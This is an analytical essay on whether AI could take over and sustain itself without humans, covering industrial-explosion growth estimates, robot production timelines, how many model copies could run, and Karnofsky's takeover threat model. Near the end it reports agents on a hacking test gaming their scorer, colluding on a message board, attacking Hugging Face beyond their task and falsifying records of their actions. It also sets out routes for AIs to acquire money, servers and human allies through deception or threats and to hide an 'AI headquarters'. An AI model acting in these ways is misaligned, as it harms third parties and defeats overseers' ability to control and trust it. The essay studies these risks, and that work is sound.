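Economists' estimates of r for labour and capital run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world. Forethought doubts that these estimates are a good guide to AI research, where the scarce input is computing power. Economists mostly measured r where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so using it to predict the effect of a millionfold increase in labour means extrapolating far beyond the data. The estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, not improvements in how fast or how well they think. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because people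 find new ways of working that suit whatever has become cheap.

These complaints are fair, but they apply less to factories than to software. Forethought itself notes that a washing machine maker has much less to gain from optimising every step than an AI laboratory. By one estimate, r is about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which means unlimited thinking could raise output about sixfold with the same number of machines.

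The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a similar view from the history of automation. They treat the economy as a chain of tasks in which the slowest ones limit total output. When they freeze the set of automated tasks in their model, growth falls sharply, even though the machines doing those tasks keep improving. They forecast that AI will lead to explosive growth that starts very slowly, with only 4% extra output by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

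The analysis so far holds capital, K, fixed or lets it grow slowly. The ceiling in the worked example is 2K, so if K doubled every year, the ceiling would too. Capital grows slowly today largely because new machines need workers, who can't be manufactured. If robots could do every factory job, including making more robots, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that if production were automated to the point where machines could copy themselves, the growth rate would rise dramatically, even if people still did all the research.

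### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published as a rough research note, divides an industrial explosion into three stages: AI directing human workers, then robot factories that need no human workers, then molecular-scale machines.

While people still do the manual work, AI would watch them through cameras and microphones and advise each of them in real time. Forethought estimates that workers might become about twice as productive, firms might become about three times as well run, and the number of manual workers might double as AI took over office jobs. Together these gains multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. A short summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says the increase could happen within a few years.

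That looks too generous. Twice as many workers, each twice as good, would supply four times the labour, but they would share the same machines. The formula above then gives 1.6 times the output at r = −1 and 1.8 times at r = −0.4. Output would rise further if the extra workers kept the machines running at night. The threefold gain from better management is also doubtful. According to figures that Damon Binder collects in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a plant better than 90% of its rivals gets only about 50% more out of its inputs than the average plant, and only a third of the variation between plants comes from things that AI could plausibly fix. The threefold estimate may not measure quite the same thing, but on Binder's figures the whole stage might only double output.

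In the robot-factory stage, a network of factories would grow by making the parts for its own machines, without any single robot copying itself. Forethought estimates the network's growth rate in two ways.

- American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks that superhuman management would cut this to a year or less.
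- A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do the work of six such people, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would earn back its price in five months. Having to build new factories, and to build them quickly, stretches this to between one and two years, and free AI labour brings it back to about one.

The first estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers rely on, and the second depends on a robot that does not exist. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but human workers built them and customers wanted to buy them.

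Forethought then expects growth to accelerate, because industries' costs fall as they produce more. In the American economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production, and Forethought guesses that robots would need between one and five doublings. Suppose robots need three, and halving their cost also halves the doubling time. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. Those nine doublings take five and a quarter years, and the total never reaches six years however many follow. Forethought estimates that the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, roughly 30 doublings from today. It is unrealistic to expect that many robots within six years, but the calculation shows how strongly the result depends on the assumption about falling costs.

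Forethought uses animals to estimate the maximum growth rate of an industry of microscopic machines. Bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so it bases its estimate on fruit flies, which double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. But flies in a jar eat sugar and yeast that they didn't make, while an industry that copied itself would have to make all of its own supplies. The comparison shows that small organisms can reproduce quickly, but it is little help in estimating how soon anyone could design microscopic machines that build power stations.

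### A growth rate from government statistics

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) and the longer series of posts it is based on give a more careful estimate. Damon Binder works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and the series grew out of a project that Holden Karnofsky started. Binder uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

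He uses the tables in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with tables of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That is impressive, but Leontief was forecasting a familiar economy five years ahead.

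The calculation is easiest to see with a single good. Suppose that making a dollar's worth of output uses up m dollars of materials and wears out w dollars of equipment, and that it takes k dollars of equipment to produce a dollar's worth a year. If nobody consumes anything, the rest goes into new equipment and the economy grows at a yearly rate of

g = (1 − m − w) / k

If m is 0.45, w is 0.05 and k is 1, then g is 0.5 and output doubles every ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years. Binder solves the same problem for hundreds of industries at once, using a result from John von Neumann. The real economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

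*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates how fast industry could grow if robots and computing replaced workers. The cost of the robots and computing hardly affects the result, since a $30,000 robot that replaced one worker at $30 an hour, around the clock, would pay for itself in six weeks. After allowing for poorer ores, cleaner energy and construction time, the paper estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run at the pace they could sustain in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. These rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years when people consume a realistic share of the output.

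These figures describe an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. The American economy makes plenty of consumer goods and few machine tools, so *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long the shift would take without lowering living standards. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy grows slowest because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. At today's working hours, energy output doubles after a little over four years and again in about two more. Running all equipment non-stop would cut the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic building times push it back to about four. If owners reinvested only 30% of output and construction took a year, the first doubling would still take less than seven years. In the non-stop case, the model has more than 20 million robots at work by the fourth year.

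Binder thinks the long-run rate could be about twice as fast without any new inventions. An economy with no human staff would not need offices or canteens. It could build machines cheaply and replace them often, since a machine designed to last 30 years would spend most of that time as a tiny part of a much larger economy. It could also go back to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed more people but needed less equipment per ton. That makes sense once labour is nearly free. With these changes, he gets doubling times between four and eight months.

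### The limit set by energy payback

Binder also asks how fast growth could become with better technology, and he looks for the answer in energy. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than the panels can pay for new ones, so for a payback time T,

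g ≤ 1/T, and the doubling time is at least 0.69 × T

The panel with a ten-day payback time therefore allows a doubling every seven days at best. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar power with today's methods has a payback time of about 1.6 years, so it could not double faster than about every 13 months. When he includes every other industry, that minimum rises to about 17 months. Fossil fuels have a much shorter payback time, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

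He then designs the lightest solar power system he can, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. The panels are thin plastic film that rolls out across the ground and lasts only a year, and batteries made from iron ore store energy for the night. If the system is 1,000 kilometres from its users, it takes about ten days to generate as much energy as went into it. When he adds the energy that goes into the factories and the time the materials spend in processing, the shortest possible doubling time is about 16 days. Long transport delays increase it to around a month.

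This is an upper limit on growth, not a forecast. It assumes a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes commercially and a battery catalyst that has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also warns that robots, vehicles and chips, which need much longer supply chains, might limit growth more than energy would. But his analysis makes it hard to claim that energy alone would hold an automated economy to anything like today's growth rate.

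### What the fast forecasts take for granted

The estimates rest on several assumptions, some of them generous to rapid growth and some not.

- AI can do every job that physical production needs, including repairs and odd jobs, and somebody has already done the research that makes this possible.
- Replacing a worker takes a robot body that costs about $30,000 and roughly as much computing as the human brain does, on an estimate whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.
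- Factories run for much longer hours than they do now, and buildings go up in months.
- Owners put a large share of output back into growth, and the country keeps its existing foreign trade.
- Governments, investors and voters let it happen.
- Production methods otherwise stay as they were in the United States in 2017, with no new inventions and no savings from larger scale.

The last of these makes Binder's estimates too low, if anything. Binder tested costs ten times higher for robots and computing, and still found that the economy would double in just over two years. He concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could seriously slow growth, though he expects those costs to fall quickly.

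Full automation matters most to how fast production could grow, but Binder argues that a few tasks left to humans would make less difference than people think. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. The arithmetic is right as long as the freed workers have the right skills, live in the right places and want the jobs. Those conditions are much more plausible if people are cooperating with the build-out than if an AI is trying to get rid of them. Binder also says that the usual forecasts of slow growth amount to predicting that full automation will not happen. He allows that this may be correct, but calls it a claim about technology, not economics.

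Binder has less to say about whether people will go along with an industrial explosion. He argues that if one country bans the robots, another will allow them and become vastly richer. That is plausible for governments that want growth, but an AI that tried to build such an industry against people's wishes could not hide a power station, and suppliers would not compete to sell it machine tools. It would have a much easier time if it waited while people built the industry for their own reasons. The EA Forum user who reposted Binder's interview with Fin Moorhouse, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely one is. That seems right. Binder's timeline also starts only when full automation arrives, and he does not claim to know whether that will be 2030 or 2050.

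### When AI could manage alone

People who have looked at the same evidence can disagree by decades about when AI will no longer need humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Ajeya Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee says 20 years is the earliest date that sounds plausible to him, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening by then. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

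Lee's reporting on robots leads him to expect that they will spread slowly even once they work well. Six years earlier he had visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects repairs, maintenance and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving taxis work too, and he expects them to need years more to replace most human drivers. Once a humanoid robot really matched a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach the 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired machines needed.

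Since his median is 50 years, Lee must think the first such robot is at least 30 years away. He thinks the problem is the robot's body rather than its intelligence, because he has said that the necessary cognitive abilities might well arrive within ten years. A human hand has many touch sensors and fine control, and a human body can work for decades with food and rest. A robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs every few days is a poor substitute.

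Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is bad, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI would turn the robots that companies already make into useful workers. Binder's historical examples support her by showing that people can do a lot with crude hands if they control them skillfully. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses that have no sense of touch. His examples don't show how long a robot lasts before it breaks.

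Differences in growth rates can explain much of the gap between Cotra's and Lee's dates. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year. If production doubles every year and no robot breaks, the total passes ten million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. If production doubles every two years, the same totals take about 17 and 24 years. So Cotra's date is possible if growth is fast and about ten million robots are enough, and Lee's earliest date follows if growth is slightly slower and somewhat more robots are needed. Durability can matter more than either. Keeping ten million robots at work takes two million new ones a year if each lasts five years, but 520 million a year if each lasts a week.

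Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few jobs to be automated. Lee expects companies to use cheap specialised machines for 95 to 99% of a task and pay a person to do the rest, because a humanoid robot that could do the whole task would cost more. If a mine in Chile needs somebody to do the last 1%, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra expects robots to learn the hard physical tasks at about the same time, as AI did with coding, conversation and essay writing, once developers train them on a broad enough range of work.

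Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge before anyone disappears, and that a very capable AI could start badly and learn by trial and error. Her first reply seems better, because trial and error would require the same slow rounds of testing that held up the laboratory projects in the previous section.

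How many people AI needs may matter more than whether it needs any. Cotra asked whether an AI population might get by much sooner if it had a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Lee agreed that a society run this way could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, and later said he did not know whether the number was millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers. She wants somebody to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it shrinks, because once it fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors would be enough to keep a hostile AI going.

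Cotra said she would push back her date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years. Lee said he would bring his date forward if the number of humanoid robots grew rapidly, even if they had poor hands, as long as they were cheap and reliable. Cotra also considers another route possible, in which a superintelligence develops tiny self-copying machines through laboratory work, and Lee accepts that he cannot rule this out.

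### Chips, power and robots in 2026

AI companies are already short of things that take years to build. Cotra says they are straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips they use, and that it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be very profitable, but he doubts that robots would speed them up much. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work and that the factories are short of people who know how to fix those machines.

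In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year would be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the capital in an automated economy, so builders could make up for long delays by starting more factories. He admitted that he had not looked into chips in detail and might have missed the problem by grouping them into a larger category in his tables. Another reader gave computer memory as an example of demand outrunning supply. A third suggested that only the most advanced chips might be hard to scale up, because they depend on specialised machines for printing circuits, while older designs would be easier. Binder's argument is strong for an economy that has already rebuilt itself for growth, but the first reader's is better for the first few years, when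 a shortage of one kind of factory could hold up everything that needs its products.

Electricity is the slowest part of Binder's transition. *The Rise of AI*, a study from an American energy think tank, counts hundreds of planned data centres that would each draw more than 300 megawatts, many of them more than a gigawatt, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. Their developers often want to finish within two or three years. The study finds no precedent for this in the history of power companies, which had grown used to flat demand and now lack the suppliers and trained workers to keep up. Binder estimates that robot crews would put up large buildings in about six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so that pace is possible for a single factory on a prepared site. A new data centre also needs a connection to the grid, and in many cases a new power plant.

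Robot production is further behind. As Cotra understands it, companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 ever made by 2025. Prices have fallen for small models, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

Binder checks his forecast of more than 20 million robots within four years against an estimate from Epoch AI, which considered it plausible that companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. Going from 10,000 a year in 2026 to five million in 2030 would take nine doublings, or one about every five months. Production of established kinds of robot has taken 10 to 16 months to double, and at that pace companies would make between 80,000 and 280,000 humanoids in 2030. But Binder expects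 most of the workers in an automated economy to be robotic arms, driverless excavators and cranes, and wheeled machines with grippers rather than humanoids, and companies have been building industrial arms for more than 50 years.

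## How many copies could run, and what numbers add

Companies have to build robots one at a time, and they made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* But a trained AI model is a very large file, so anyone who has it and enough chips can run many copies at once, each starting with everything the original learned in training. Karnofsky's premise R2 relies on this, and the premise could come true long before robots are common.

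### Training takes far more computing than running

Training a model requires processing an enormous amount of text and practice problems, while running the finished model requires only the arithmetic for each new piece of output. Researchers measure this arithmetic in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications). When training ends, the company can use the same computers to run copies of the model.

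Dividing the computing that went into training by what one copy uses each second gives the number of seconds a single copy could run for. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

copies running for a year = training compute / (compute per copy per second × 3.15 × 10⁷)

In a footnote to his 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run each copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years of running time, which is enough to run his "several hundred million copies" for about a year each. He notes that this is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. It is also about 6% of the world's working-age population. A copy that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, so 317 million copies would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people with 40-hour jobs.

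The formula gives an amount of work, which the owner can divide in different ways. If training had taken three months, the same computers could run four times as many copies for three months. The owner could also run fewer copies faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. That would equal the thinking time of 50 million people, but the forecast depends on large gains in efficiency during 2027.

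Karnofsky's inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing human-level AI would need. His figure for running one copy is a tenth of her central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. If he had used 10¹⁵ for running and 10²⁹ for training, the formula would have given about three million copies. He says that using the report's central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, but human-level AI would then arrive later. His estimate of the number of copies is best treated as a 2022 guess about a system that did not exist, and it could well be off by a factor of a hundred.

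### The calculation with figures from 2025 and 2026

The largest training run in an Epoch AI list of key findings is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed, although later models may have used more.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is about eight a second. A copy producing text at that speed would need 0.8 to 5 trillion FLOP per second. With a training run the size of Grok 4's, the formula gives 3 to 19 million copies running for a year. Because this combines figures for two companies' models, only the order of magnitude is informative.

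However, a token from a model may accomplish less than a token of human thought, because reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. To match that person's speed, it would have to produce between 28 and 278 tokens a second, 3 to 33 times the human rate.

| Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year |
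|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 317 million |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5 at human thinking speed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹² | 3 to 19 million |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5 at its real token use on software tasks | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 95,000 to 5.7 million |

If a model thinks ten times as long about each task, a company can run only a tenth as many copies on the same chips, so companies have to choose between getting the best work out of a model and running the most copies. At the expensive end of the range, a copy of GPT-5 costs slightly more to run than Karnofsky's hypothetical human-level AI but can do far less.

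The training figure is likely to catch up with Karnofsky's. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would grow from the size of Grok 4's to 10³⁰ FLOP in under five years, well before 2036. The number of copies would grow as fast only if running each copy did not come to require more computing.

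Denain and colleagues started from the chips OpenAI had for running models in 2025, rather than from the training formula. These were equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the calculation allowed for such chips doing only 5 to 30% of the work they could in theory. They combined this with an estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages to get about 19 trillion tokens a day. That would match the output of 80 million workers if converted at human thinking speed, or 2.4 to 24 million if converted using GPT-5's token use on software tasks.

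Their final estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The article's abstract gives "tens of millions" instead. If they had assumed that matching a person takes as much computing as a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they would have estimated only about 100,000. Much of the spread arises because nobody knows how to convert a model's output into human working days.

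Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, given the supply of the fast memory those chips need, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model that carries out a task in many steps. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips could run between 33 and 171 million agents using today's best models. If these agents worked nonstop, they would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

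These totals cover all the world's chips, which many companies own and use for many purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. With the same share of Li and Bye's total, the three could run about 7 to 51 million agents, leaving no computing for training. One company would therefore be unable to run several hundred million copies of its best model in 2027.

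It might soon be within reach. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate and each worker needed the same computing, the 7 million of 2025 would pass 300 million in a little over three years. Capacity for running agents has grown even faster, by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Nvidia's previous change of chip generation gave eight times the capacity per chip, and the next should give about 2.2 times. The figures also describe the hardware's theoretical capacity. When Epoch AI checked its estimate for one chip with a real model,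 the chip reached about half the estimated capacity.

### What copies cost and what they can do

Karnofsky expects owners to run huge numbers of copies because it will be profitable, so the number depends on what the copies cost and who will pay for them. Denain and colleagues give the example of an hour's debugging, which costs $50 to $100 if an engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. At GPT-5's rate, 300 million copies working eight hours a day would cost $2.4 billion to $24 billion a day, or roughly $0.9 trillion to $8.8 trillion a year.

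Li and Bye find a similar gap between what companies could run and what customers now pay for. If only a fifth of the computing they count went to paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye do not know whether demand will grow fast enough to avoid a glut of idle agents.

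One reader objected that current prices are a poor guide because they halve every quarter. Epoch AI measured a fall of 47% a quarter for a given level of performance, or about 13-fold a year, so the cost objection weakens quickly for any fixed level of skill. The objection remains stronger for the best models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects scarce chips to drive up the price of those models while most people move to smaller ones. A group of AIs that needed the most capable model would have to compete with paying customers for it.

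Agents also need fast memory, which a count of FLOP leaves out. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents process on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, are text they have already read. Rereading takes little computation, but the text has to stay in fast memory, which is already scarce. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. An estimate based on training compute could therefore overstate how many agents a company can run, even if its arithmetic is right.

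Copies of current systems would be useful only for certain jobs. Denain and colleagues counted the workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks that AI can already do, and they stress that current systems cannot replace 7 million employees. The tasks behind their lower figure are all software tasks. Seven million programmers who cannot reliably run a business or a laboratory are much less of a threat than seven million people with the usual mix of skills. This limit would not apply to the AI Karnofsky assumes, which can do whatever a skilled remote worker can. It is an objection to premise R1, that developers will build human-level AI, and it will matter less as models improve.

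### Organising millions of workers

A large workforce also has to divide up its work, and the economist Phil Trammell thinks most forecasts of AI progress ignore how hard that is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that do the same work produce nothing extra. More researchers help only if they can work on different things at the same time and then combine the results. In its simplest form, his proposal is

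useful research effort = min(N, P)

N is the effort available, and P is the most effort that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. Once N exceeds P, more copies add nothing until somebody finds better ways to organise them. If P grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress can explode as the usual models predict. If P grows more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if P only just keeps up with ordinary growth, there may be no explosion. Trammell says economists have barely studied how fast P grows. He suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents and seeing when the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

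The substitution formula from the previous section also implies that, at r = −0.2, an unlimited number of AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software only about 30-fold, though Forethought doubts that the formula applies.

AI copies have advantages that human organisations lack. They can start with identical knowledge and share notes and code without years of training, and they are unlikely to leave and found a competitor. Trammell expects the switch from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time improvement in how many can work together. That improvement might be enough for a takeover, which does not need research to speed up forever.

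Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n copies each estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of q. Averaging their answers then gives the same accuracy as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)q)

independent estimates. With q = 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent ones, and a million are worth ten. However many copies there are, they can never be worth more than 1/q. The formula does not apply to copies doing different jobs, so it is no reason to think that a million programmers would write only ten programs' worth of code. But it does apply to shared judgements, such as whether a plan will work or whether humans have noticed it.

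Trammell similarly suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed with each other. He thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to change than brains. More varied copies would make fewer shared errors, but they might also be less likely to have the common goal that Karnofsky's premise R3 requires.

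### Why numbers do not remove a physical limit

Copies add thinking labour, which the sceptics already assume is plentiful. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again. With an accurate simulation of the production line they could run tests in parallel, but somebody would first have to build the simulation.

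The same is true of the protein experiments in which GPT-5 designed the mixtures. A billion copies would have waited as long as one did for each round of reactions, though they might have chosen better mixtures and needed fewer rounds. They could also have run many more projects at once, but only with more robots, reagents and laboratory space.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical side of research will probably have advanced proportionally less than anything digital. In medicine, the drugs that pass clinical trials by then are already in development. According to the report, delays in physical research will give people strong reasons to find ways around them with AI's help.

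Large numbers of copies could still matter a great deal for work that can be done through a computer, such as writing software, breaking into other systems and earning money. The copies might use that money to pay for physical help and buy machines, which would loosen the limit set by physical capital. How fast they could do this would depend on suppliers and owners as well as on their own numbers.

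### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone began working together. They were among tens of thousands it had launched on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The test's makers estimate that a mistake left 30 to 40% of its programs impossible to break into by the method the agents had to use. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started leaving messages where the others could find them. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

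Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data there.

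METR thinks the agents wanted passing scores, not power. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, rather than for the answers to their tasks. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions, on a small scale. Whenever they explained why they wanted to do this, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. The agents' goals conflicted with OpenAI's, so they were misaligned in the sense used here, but nothing suggests that they wanted lasting control of anything.

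The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One set up research projects and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work traceable to it. The agents developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing plans. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone.

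By 13 July, however, they had not reached their main goal of finding a general way around the scorer they imagined. METR finds it hard to say how much their cooperation helped and how much it distracted them. They sometimes duplicated work or fell into conflict. They also shared a mistake. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. Over the following days, hundreds of agents put most of their effort into disguising it, because they had read the paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI never ran such a check, so they could have submitted the answers without disguising the cheat.

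METR warns that its account has weaknesses. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The agents' records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident. METR found them often unreliable and worries that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

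The thousand agents in this incident were too noisy to go unnoticed, but noticing them did not stop them at once. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July and led to a security investigation. OpenAI wiped the system the agents had been using for messages and restarted its experiments on 7 July, but a day later a new message board had appeared. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, most had already stopped, a large fraction of them at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a "major warning shot".

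About 95% of the AIs in the attack were copies of a single OpenAI research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so they all had the same maker and, in this test, faced much the same problem. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some situations. The episode is good evidence that copies with a common aim can organise themselves without a human leader or a plan made in advance, but much weaker evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that AIs from rival companies would join forces against people. METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, which suggests that the behaviour is not limited to one model. Even so, agents that cooperate with their own copies might treat a rival company's agents as opponents.

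## How software could get physical work done and win control of resources

Software can act on the physical world only through people or machines that follow its instructions. A million copies of a model could design a factory, but somebody still has to own the land, pour the concrete and connect the power. Karnofsky's premise R4 is that AIs will gain money, servers, human allies and control over machines while they wait, but Lee's premise L3 is that the people who hold these resources now will keep them.

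### Money, allies and machines

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky describes three main routes. AIs with the skills of highly paid people could make money through trading and research, then rent servers, which can be done remotely, to run more copies of themselves. He thinks enough of them could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. They could also recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them, through deception, threats, or honest promises to treat their helpers better once the AIs were in charge. Finally, companies and armies may by then have put AIs in charge of cars, robots and drones because it was profitable or useful.

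The AIs would still be vulnerable because most of their servers would be in a few places that people could attack or switch off. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. A human ally might own it on paper, or the AIs might secretly use the computers of the company running them while appearing to do their normal work. Karnofsky thinks a headquarters could become so dangerous that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People could shut down any AIs they caught helping it, but they would then struggle to get much use out of their own servers and robots.

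Karnofsky thinks the danger would remain even if only a few AIs were running. If human-level AI used a tiny part of the world's computing power, an escaped AI would find plenty of computers to rent and little competition for them. From the outside, it might look like a group of people running a trading firm.

He calls these examples speculative, and the earning step is harder than it looks. One reader at Understanding AI pointed out that businesses will use the same AI to look for easy profits, leaving few for a newcomer. A hostile AI could still earn ordinary wages for useful work, but its owner would normally collect them. The AI would have to divert the money or work for customers who did not know or care who they were paying.

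### Building an army in secret, or being put in charge of one

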